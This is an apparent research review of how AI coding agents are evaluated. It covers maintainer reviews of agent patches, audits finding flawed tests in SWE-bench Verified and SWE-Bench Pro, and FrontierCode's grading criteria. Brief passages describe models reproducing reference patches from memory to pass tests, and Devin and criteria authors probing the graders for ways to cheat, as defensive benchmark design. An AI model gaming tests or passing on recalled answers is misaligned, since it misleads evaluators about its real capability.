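METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, published agents' code next to the human versions, which makes the different kinds of objection easier to see. METR's staff assigned Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and reviewed the code themselves.

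One stdlib task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji, which a computer may store as several units. The agent's version passed all 26 human-written test cases, and the reviewers considered it functionally identical to the human version. They still objected that it was longer, checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily, and did not use an existing function for counting characters. It also lacked adequate tests and documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person could fix it in 15 minutes.

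A Hypothesis issue shows a failure of core functionality. Hypothesis generates test inputs of a given type, and a user wanted it to accept a type alias, which is a second name for an existing type. The agent's code looked up the original type and generated values for it, even when users had registered their own way of generating values for the alias, which should take priority. Two of the human-written tests checked this case and failed.

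The third patch was harder to judge. The task was to write a stdlib function, forEach, that runs given code on each element of an array. The agent's version returned the array, while the human's returned nothing. The agent's version also skipped empty positions in some array-like objects, while the human's processed them. The tests covered neither difference, and the reviewer couldn't tell from the issue which behaviour was right. The reviewer recorded the core functionality as correct and rejected the patch for its tests, documentation and formatting. PatchDiff's judges might well have called it uncertain.

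The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its runs. The staff reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and judged none mergeable as it stood, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem found | Patches that failed the tests | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Inadequate tests | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
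| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other code quality problems | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

The 2025 reviewers accepted none of the four patches, but four is too few to show that the acceptance rate was lower than in the 2026 study. Even if reviewers would accept half of all such patches, they would reject four in a row about one time in 16. The 2025 tasks were also harder. Their human patches changed more than 500 lines on average, against about 17 in the 2026 sample. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, which the 2026 maintainers were told to ignore. That difference alone doesn't explain the four rejections, because every patch had at least three of the five problems.

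The reviewers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four passing patches mergeable. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each of the 18 tasks. METR calls the repair times very rough, but if they are close to correct, a rejected patch can still save someone a lot of work.

### One attempt, without automated checks

The 2026 study also measured first attempts. The agents never saw the maintainers' comments, although in real projects a request for changes often leads to a second version. *Merged, Not Measured* cites research on pull requests by the agent Claude Code. Most were merged, but nearly half of the merged ones needed human revision first. METR does not claim that the models cannot pass review, and expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems.

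The maintainers could not run automated checks, because those did not work on the old copies of the projects. They knew only that each patch had passed a set of tests. The effect on their verdicts is unclear, since some may have looked less closely for bugs after hearing that the tests had passed, and others may have been cautious about code they couldn't try. Judging by the 2025 study, telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests favoured the agents.

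The study covers only three of the benchmark's 12 projects. The models scored about as well on these 95 tasks as on the whole benchmark, so the tasks don't seem unusually hard, but the four maintainers still may not be typical. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records a significant upgrade in February 2026 to the set-up that ran the models. The study used earlier runs, and the researchers guess that the older set-up lowered the test scores and the maintainers' verdicts about equally.

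### The dispute over progress

The study's weakest result concerns change over time. Across the models' release dates, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5), a difference that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among models that led the field when they came out, a group that excludes GPT-5, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is indistinguishable from zero. In scikit-learn, the estimate has the opposite sign.

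The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much bolder conclusion from the same chart. It argued that merge rates had not risen since early 2025, and that language models had therefore not improved at programming for over a year. The post compared how well a rising line, a single step up and a flat line predicted the five models' merge rates. It fitted each to four of the models and predicted the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The flat line had the smallest average squared error, at 0.0100, followed by the step at 0.0117 and the rising line at 0.0129.

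Those errors correspond to typical misses of about 10, 11 and 11 percentage points, so the three descriptions were almost equally inaccurate. With only five data points, leaving one out can change a fitted line's slope sharply, and a flat line may have the lowest error even if the true rate is rising. A flat line would also mean there was no improvement in late 2024, although the post describes one in the chart.

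Critics of the post objected that GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model in the sample, and that an all-or-nothing verdict hides partial progress. The reasons for rejection support the second objection. The acceptance rate hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many failures went from not passing the tests to needing tidier code, an improvement that matters to whoever has to finish the patch.

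According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, argued that even a tenfold gap soon disappears if AI capabilities double every three to six months. The relevant measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, on which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the tests judged success and 8 minutes when the maintainers did. At the pace Becker assumes, models would close that gap in roughly 8 to 16 months. This requires acceptance by maintainers to improve as fast as other capabilities, which the study's data are too noisy to confirm or refute.

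### Evidence on newer models

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. As of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research reports, contained no repeat of the study with newer models. METR's work on developer productivity does hint at a change. A trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. In a February 2026 update, quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, the researchers thought that developers were probably gaining more from the tools by then, but called their data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

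Later benchmarks approximate a maintainer's verdict without asking a maintainer each time. FrontierCode turns maintainers' standards into grading criteria. Senior SWE-Bench uses a panel of models to judge whether a working solution is also "tasteful". In the July 2026 Senior SWE-Bench results, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place, each at 34.7% for a single attempt (Ehrenberg, 2026). This figure can't be compared with the 23% that maintainers would have merged, because the tasks and judges are different.

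*SecProbe* (2026) provides some newer evidence from security repairs, though only about correctness. GPT-5.6-Luna rated each of 353 patches twice on a 100-point scale, and a human expert decided the 41 cases in which the ratings differed by more than 20 points. The expert found that 8 of the 100 patches that had passed the tests were incomplete. The true number may be higher because the expert did not review patches with closer ratings.

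## OpenAI's engineers compare task descriptions with their tests

METR had maintainers judge patches, but in three reviews since 2024 OpenAI has had software engineers judge the benchmark tasks by comparing each task's description with its hidden tests. The engineers had to decide whether a competent programmer, given only the description, could write a patch that passes the tests. If not, failing the tests is no evidence that a patch is wrong.

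### Three reviewers for each of 1,699 tasks

In SWE-bench, the agent gets only the issue text and the code before the fix. The tests come from the pull request that resolved the issue. Developers wrote them to check their own solution, often after a discussion that the agent can't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the setting. The test requires a warning in the exact words they chose, including the version that would remove the setting, and nobody could work out those words from the user's question.

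To find such problems, OpenAI recruited 93 developers who knew Python. They didn't need to know the projects, but they had to pass an entry test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any task that even one reviewer rated 2 or 3 on either question.

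Reviewers flagged the descriptions of 38.3% of the tasks and the tests of 61.1%. Counting other faults as well, OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks and chose the 500 in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the reviewers had removed impossible ones.

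OpenAI expected this rule to throw out some good tasks, but it also let bad ones through. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes two recurring mistakes in human labels for datasets of this kind. Reviewers accepted descriptions that left key information behind an external link, and they accepted tests that required an exact error message the description didn't give.

### Six or more reviewers for 138 failed tasks

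In the six months to February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

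The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user wanted pyreverse to read type hints, which are notes in Python code that record what type a value should have. The developers' solution added a helper function named `get_annotation`, and their test file imports it by name, but the task description doesn't mention it. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function of that name, Python stops with an import error while loading the test file, before running any of its tests.

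The other example OpenAI works through concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that an answer was missing. With *a* = 289, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, the function didn't return zero, which is a solution because 17 divides 289 exactly. An agent can fix this by including zero whenever *p* divides *a*.

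The pull request behind the task also resolved two other issues and extended the function to composite moduli (values of *p* that are not prime). The tests cover all three issues, but the benchmark's description contains only the text of the issue about the missing zero. OpenAI often saw models fix that issue correctly and then fail the tests for the other two.

These two tasks need different fixes. In the pylint task, the tests are at fault, and a fairer test would run pyreverse on the user's example and inspect the diagram. Someone would still have to decide which diagrams are acceptable, because the user asked only for "something like" `a : String`, and developers who discussed the issue thought the type hint in the user's example was incorrect. In the SymPy task, the tests match the pull request, but the description is incomplete. A patch that only adds the missing zero does what the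 description asks but only part of what the pull request does, so a reviewer has to decide which of the two sets the requirement before judging the patch.

Some models passed tests that they could not have passed from the description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One Django task needs a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly require, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce reference patches or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

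### How much of the whole benchmark is flawed?

OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because a model kept failing them. Faulty tests cause failures, so these tasks are more likely to be flawed than the rest, and the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because this audit didn't cover the other 362.

An earlier estimate, in Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (June 2025), was lower. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading systems had all failed, and judged 14 invalid. They applied that rate to the other tasks that few or none of the systems had solved, and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. They aimed to be strict. They called one task invalid because the issue mentioned negative hours and the tests also covered negative minutes, which many developers would consider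 a fair inference.

Only one of these estimates is based on all 500 tasks, and it relies on models as judges. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests. They asked each model whether every reasonable correct fix would pass, and flagged a task only if both predicted that some would fail. They first tried the method on 206 tasks already classified as sound or overly strict using human reviews and agents' results. It flagged 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. On SWE-bench Verified, it flagged 117 tasks, or 23%.

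Aggarwal and Hu then checked the verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests, and made sure that the new versions still failed on the unrepaired code and passed with the reference patch. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% now passed. But loosening a test can also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of those they inspected had missed a related case. So 61% is an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that the original tests wrongly rejected.

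### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to avoid these problems. Its public set has 731 tasks, and people added written requirements and interface details to each issue. The day after OpenAI recommended it, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks, with analysis by Claude. One task was to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address.

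OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. By then the best models' score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit began with an automatic filter that examined each task's instructions, tests and attempts by models, and marked 286 tasks as suspicious. Two separate reviews of those tasks followed.

In one, AI agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task. They could read the project's code, run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. OpenAI ran each investigation several times, and a researcher then read the summaries, made the final judgement and labelled the faults. This route found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

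In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task after training on the benchmark and the categories of fault. Each engineer judged the task from its description, tests and reference patch before being allowed to see the automatic analysis, which reduced the risk that they would adopt its conclusion. They labelled the type and severity of each fault, cited concrete evidence, and passed on disagreements and doubtful cases for further review. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

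The engineers' categories overlapped with those from the agents' route in 74% of cases. This figure doesn't measure how often the five engineers agreed with one another. The largest difference was in tests with low coverage, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% by the agents' route. OpenAI notes that the engineers more often gave a task several labels, and concludes that the agents' route undercounted overlapping faults. The starting material may also have contributed, because an overly strict test produces failed attempts that an agent can investigate, while a missing test produces no failures.

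The engineers saw the reference patch from the start, which could have made other solutions look wrong to them. Aggarwal and Hu tested for this effect in their model judges. Adding the reference patch changed the verdict on 5 of 138 tasks, about as many as changed when they repeated the run. This suggests the patch had little effect on the models, but they didn't test whether it affects people.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. OpenAI sells models that such benchmarks rank, so it had an interest in the result. But Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, soon changed an even larger share of the tasks. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged ones. About half of the 480 had faults in the grading set-up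 or software environment. In 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted.

OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, but the task descriptions in those could still be incomplete. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE. DeepSWE's builders wrote its task descriptions from scratch and reviewed them, yet *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 as underspecified.

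### Why a description can fail to settle correctness

Most of these faults would matter just as much if a person were judging the patch. A reviewer who uses the description to settle a disputed case can find that it doesn't cover the case, or that it is ambiguous, contradictory, or wrong about what people wanted.

Of the 156 tasks, 141 had tests that enforced requirements missing from the instructions. Dan and colleagues describe one such task from vuls, a security scanner, in which agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of the application's folder. Two agents did so and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample" because the reference patch removes the ".app" ending, but the instructions didn't mention removing it.

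A description can also omit details that came up in later discussion. *PAIChecker* (2026) compared all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the pull requests behind them and found a mismatch in 68. In 12 of those, the pull request resolved several issues but the description covered only one, as in the SymPy task. In another 12, the person who reported the problem added details later in the discussion.

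In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) looked for ambiguity in 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters the blood of people with kidney failure. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each requirement into formal logic five times, then used a solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, to check whether the five translations were equivalent. The translations were not all equivalent for 12 of the requirements.

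Two of the requirements set limits for detecting air in the blood line, one for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and the other for "200 to 400 mL/min". Both ranges include 200, so a programmer has to decide how to treat a flow of exactly 200, and the translations disagreed about it. That flow is a distinguishing input for two readings of the requirements, just as [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] was for the two remove-duplicates programs. The method can miss an ambiguity if the model interprets the text the same way all five times, and some disagreements may come from the model's mistakes instead of the wording.

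The Decoder reports that in one task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary, the description specified one space but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Dan and colleagues counted 15 tasks whose main fault was a conflict between instructions and tests. An engineer who can read both can easily see the conflict, but the agent has only the instructions and can't know there is one.

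A requirement that misstates what was wanted is the hardest fault to find by reading, because it can still be clear. Hall and Eiers wrote a plausible faulty version of each of their 64 requirements. For example, one original requirement was that the machine disconnect and sound an alarm if the cleaning fluid fell below 33°C, and the faulty version required the opposite. They put each faulty version in turn among the 63 unaltered requirements, and the solver found no contradiction in any of the 64 cases. It detected 63 of the 64 changes only when it compared the faulty requirement with the original, which is no help if the original is itself wrong and there is no correct version to compare it with.

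Tests can record a mistake in the same way. The LessWrong audit found an example in a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The developers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They corrected this later, but the benchmark took its tests from the earlier version. One test expects "false" when it checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, so an agent fails if it writes the operator correctly.

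### When nearby code or clearer wording is enough

OpenAI gave its investigator agents access to each codebase because nearby code and the project's conventions can often resolve an ambiguity in the task description. Brand and Denain thought that reviewers who relied more on such conventions might put the share of invalid tasks in SWE-bench Verified closer to 5% than 10%. The judges in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* never saw the codebase, so some of the 117 tasks they flagged may be fair to anyone who has read it. The descriptions of the few sound tasks they flagged by mistake did leave details open, such as the order of a list or the text of an error message, but nearly all the leading agents still chose what the tests required.

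Following nearby code can also lead a developer to the wrong answer. In one Django task, a form for selecting dates crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The issue doesn't specify what the form should return instead. For other invalid dates, the form already returned whatever the user had submitted, so a careful developer might well do the same here, but the test accepts only the text "0-0-0".

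A clear description can be enough for small, self-contained problems. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that AI-written formal specifications were provably equivalent to the human-written ones for 180 of 187 competition-style programming tasks. Those tasks have no users with unstated expectations and no existing code to fit in with.

Rewriting an unclear description helps too. Hall and Eiers had the model reword the 12 ambiguous hemodialysis requirements, using the points of disagreement as a guide, and all the new translations agreed. Dan and colleagues gave their revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, and added a revision to the benchmark only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no agent set-up had previously solved, and all the leading systems now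 solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the revised benchmark, although repairs to the grading software and the removal of 89 tasks also raised scores.

Clearer instructions made these tasks fair, but they didn't establish what anyone wanted. Most of the additions specified an exact value, string or order that the tests already enforced. Once the vuls instructions require that ".app" be removed, "Sample" is the right answer by definition, whether or not the scanner's users prefer it. The engineers also knew which details to add because they had the tests, whereas a team with a new request has no such list of what's missing. Likewise, the hemodialysis translations agreed after the rewording, but Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the formal version matched the intended meaning.

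### Can models tell what a description leaves open?

Three studies from 2026 suggest that models often can't find the gaps in a task description. If they could do so reliably, people would only have to answer the models' questions.

In *SpecGuardBench*, Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 291 requirements from 13 real projects, each with the codebase and a working implementation. The agents had to write automated checks based on the requirement, not the implementation. The researchers ran the checks on the correct implementation, on a version that broke the requirement, and on at least one alternative that differed only in ways the requirement allowed.

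| Agent's model | Caught the faulty version | Rejected a valid version | Judged every version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |

Many of the checks enforced implementation details that the requirement had left open, the same fault that OpenAI's engineers found in human-written tests. On a subset of 100 tasks, Zhong and colleagues showed the agents the faulty implementation instead of the correct one. Claude Opus 5 then judged every version correctly on 21% of tasks, down from 52%, and its checks rejected the correct implementation on 31%. People found such cases much easier. Two of the researchers independently judged the implementations for a sample of 50 tasks and agreed 94.7% of the time. But models had already screened out the unclear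 cases, so agreement on ordinary requests would probably be lower.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, examined whether models recognise when a rule needs judgement. A fixed check can settle whether a firm has kept its logs for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure is "adequate". Four models sorted 832 conditions by whether a fixed check could settle them. They agreed almost perfectly on clear-cut examples (kappas of 0.92 to 0.99), but much less on conditions from the EU's AI Act and US financial guidance (0.20 to 0.50).

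On the rules of a working AI agent, all four models tended to mistakenly treat matters of judgement as things a fixed check could settle. They did this for 29% to 71% of the conditions that needed judgement, though there were only 24 such conditions, a model had supplied the reference labels, and the four models were fairly old. A newer reasoning model did worse, at 92%. This error matters because the system never passes the case to a person, and agreement among the models doesn't guard against an error they share.

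Models respond much better to a missing or unclear detail once someone points it out. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaAMBIG*, collected 163 real cases in which people trying to implement a research method found an essential detail missing or unclear. The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, identified the gap in 9.6% of cases. When the researchers showed it the gap, it asked a useful question or looked in the right place for the answer 80.6% of the time. In a further experiment, supplying the missing answer raised the share of descriptions that were ready to implement from 14% to 98%. Descriptions of research methods may be harder to check than a typical bug report.

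## FrontierCode turns maintainers' standards into grading criteria

In June 2026, the AI company Cognition released FrontierCode, a benchmark meant to make a maintainer's judgement reusable. For each task, a maintainer writes down what a patch needs to be worth merging, and grading software then applies those criteria to every patch submitted. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a benchmark was needed, citing METR's finding that maintainers would refuse many patches that pass the tests.

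More than 20 developers wrote the 150 tasks, which come from 36 open-source projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. If an ordinary review takes 20 minutes, a maintainer could review 120 patches in 40 hours. Cognition runs each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, so the criteria for a task start to save time once 24 combinations of model and effort level have attempted it. Every model also faces the same standard, whereas a maintainer who reviews patches months apart may become stricter or more lenient.

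Agents get less guidance than in many benchmarks. Task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro and come with the project's rules on testing, formatting and style. Agents have to work out the rest from the codebase, as a human contributor would.

### How a patch gets its score

The grading software checks some criteria by running code and others by asking a language model.

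| What the criterion covers | How the software checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch solves the problem | Runs hidden tests |
| The same, for tasks with many valid solutions | A model adapts the hidden tests or the code so that they fit together, then the tests run |
| Whether anything else broke, and whether the code builds and follows the style rules | Runs the project's own commands |
| Whether the agent's own tests detect the problem | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
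| Whether the patch changes only what it needs to | Checks which files changed and by how much; a model may also judge the kind of change |
| Whether the code is readable, well designed and in keeping with the project | A model compares the patch with a written instruction |

Adapting the tests addresses the fault that OpenAI's engineers found in the pylint task, where the test file imported a function whose name wasn't in the description. A model can change the name in the test to match the agent's code. The adapted test runs like any other, but its result depends on the model's edit, and an edit that loosens the test too much could let a wrong patch pass. Aggarwal and Hu saw this happen when they made a model loosen sound tests.

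The check on the agent's own tests rules out tests that pass on the old code, since they can't detect the problem. But a test that fails on the old code isn't necessarily good. If the task is to add a function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, even if it never checks the result.

FrontierCode's written instructions are mostly private, but *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) has public examples of the same kind. One task is to combine a project's scattered automated checks under a single command. Under its design criterion, a patch passes if the command calls the existing checks and fails if it copies their contents, because the copies could later diverge from the originals.

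Maintainers label each criterion as a blocker, meaning they wouldn't merge a patch that fails it, or as a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. If the blockers are worth six points out of ten and four lesser criteria are worth one point each, a patch that meets every blocker and two of the lesser criteria scores 80%. If two of a model's five attempts score 80% and the other three fail a blocker, its average score is 32%, although its pass rate, the share of attempts that meet every blocker, is 40%. The pass rate can't be lower than the average score, so a model that averages 45% must have met every blocker in at least 45% of its attempts.

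### Two ways to print the same warning

Lu and colleagues published one task in detail, from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to write a helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and always prints it to standard error, the output stream that programs use for diagnostics. It then has to use the helper for every warning in the codebase. Some warnings have several lines, and there are two obvious ways to print them:

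```
// Accepted
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// Rejected
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` is the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text in the same place. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote the second version and failed a blocking criterion. Lu and colleagues object that the calling code in this version depends on the helper, `LOG_WARNING()`, also writing to `std::cerr`. If a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first line would go to the file and the second would still appear on the screen.

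The two versions behave the same on every input, so whether the rejected patch is incorrect depends on how one reads the request to "encapsulate all warning logs" in the helper. If the second line is part of the warning, the patch leaves some of the warning outside the helper and hasn't done what the maintainer asked. The maintainer's reading seems the better one, because such a helper is meant to give developers a single place to change how warnings work. However, the description refers to messages of the form `warning: <message>`, and only the first line begins that way, which supports the narrower reading.

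The objection is also more than a matter of taste, because a grader could test it by temporarily making the helper write to a file. Only the accepted version would put the whole message there. The two patches would behave differently after this foreseeable edit, even though they behave identically today.

A score of zero is harder to justify. A reviewer could ask for this small correction and then merge the patch, but the blocker gives the patch the same score as one that doesn't work at all. METR's maintainers could record such a patch as, say, 90% of the way to mergeable.

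### How authors test their own criteria

A flaw in a criterion affects the grading of every patch, so Cognition has the people who write the criteria try to break them before they are used. The writer first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and submits a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution. If it passes, the criteria can let bad code through. The writer then submits a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the criteria are too strict. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the writer creates four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check that the criteria separate better work from worse.

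An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review each task, and most tasks go back for revision several times. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

The weak point is that the same person writes the criteria and the solutions that test them, so a valid design the author never thinks of will be missing from both. Dan and colleagues met this problem when they repaired SWE-Bench Pro. They missed 39 suspect tasks on inspection and flagged them only after studying agents' failed attempts, because some faults appear only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. The four graded solutions have a similar limit. They show that the criteria rank the author's examples as intended, but another maintainer might rank a stranger's patches differently.

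Having researchers solve the tasks is especially useful for requirements that the description doesn't state, and FrontierCode has had more of these since October. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes "thoroughness" criteria for conditions that an agent should be able to infer. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, a thorough agent fixes both.

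OpenAI's reviewers usually counted a test as faulty if it enforced a requirement missing from the description. Cognition considers such a test fair if the agent could have learned the requirement from the codebase. That is reasonable for a duplicated bug, but in the Django task about invalid dates, a careful developer who followed the nearby code would have failed the test. Maintainers who have worked on a project for years may also overestimate what is obvious to a newcomer.

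FrontierCode doesn't treat the originally merged code as the right answer either. In 60% of the tasks in the first version and 80% in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request the project accepted, often because reviewers found a case that the original handled badly. In one audit, an agent discovered a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. PatchDiff and *SWE-ABS*, by contrast, took their expected results from the merged patch. But correcting the merged code may make FrontierCode's criteria stricter than the projects are in practice.

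### Scores since June 2026

In June, Lu and colleagues reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (called "Main") and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% on the hardest 50. The newsletter Import AI (2026) guessed that the benchmark might last a year.

Cognition soon issued version 1.1 and then, on 27 October, replaced it with version 2.0. The new version draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blocking criteria. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. Cognition published these scores for eight models, each at its best level of reasoning effort:

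| Model | Version 1.1, Main | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

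The most recent scores, in Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), date from 24 November. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 47.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Neon with 46.2% and GPT-6.2 Sol with 43.8%. Opus 5.5's score had risen by 1.8 points in four weeks although the model hadn't changed, so a gap of a point or two between models is weak evidence that one is better.

Scores from different versions of FrontierCode aren't comparable. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on the Main set in June, but *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports 46.5% for the same model on the Main set of version 1.1 a month later. More than half of the apparent rise to 54.6% in October therefore appeared without a newer model.

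The eight models' scores span 28 points on version 2.0, compared with 11 on version 1.1, and Cognition presents this as an advantage. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), another benchmark with expert-written tasks and criteria, four models that were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE were 34.8 points apart. A wide spread makes models easier to rank, but it doesn't show that the ranking matches what maintainers want, because an arbitrary rule that only some models happened to follow would also spread the scores.

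### What outsiders can check

Cognition sells Devin, trains its own coding models and uses FrontierCode to advertise them. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with SWE-2's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower cost. Pan and colleagues write that the principles Cognition developed for FrontierCode now also guide how it trains models. Cognition also has commercial ties to companies whose models it ranks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) is a customer story in which Silas Alberti, who co-wrote FrontierCode, praises Claude Fable 5.

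The published scores don't always favour Cognition. When FrontierCode 2.0 came out, Cognition's SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models. Its successor, SWE-2.1, reached 41.3% four weeks later. SWE-2.1 scores twice as high as the open model Kimi K3.1 on FrontierCode, but almost ten points lower than Kimi on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which Cognition didn't create. This pattern could come from training the model to write code that maintainers would merge, or from training it to suit Cognition's particular criteria. SWE-2.1 also improved a great deal on other companies' benchmarks, so narrow tuning probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

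Outsiders can't investigate further because Cognition keeps the tasks private to stop models learning the answers in training. That is a real risk, as OpenAI found when models reproduced SWE-bench patches from memory. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists scores taken from Cognition's leaderboard. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) reviewed nine coding benchmarks in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, but had to leave FrontierCode out of one analysis for lack of data. They consider written criteria a good starting point, but note that researchers still have to establish how such scores relate to code quality.

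Part of that question is whether a model applies the criteria as their author would. AI reviewers make mistakes, and a grade is reliable only if the model interprets the maintainer's standard correctly. Cognition could test this by having maintainers who didn't write the criteria judge a sample of graded patches without seeing the scores.

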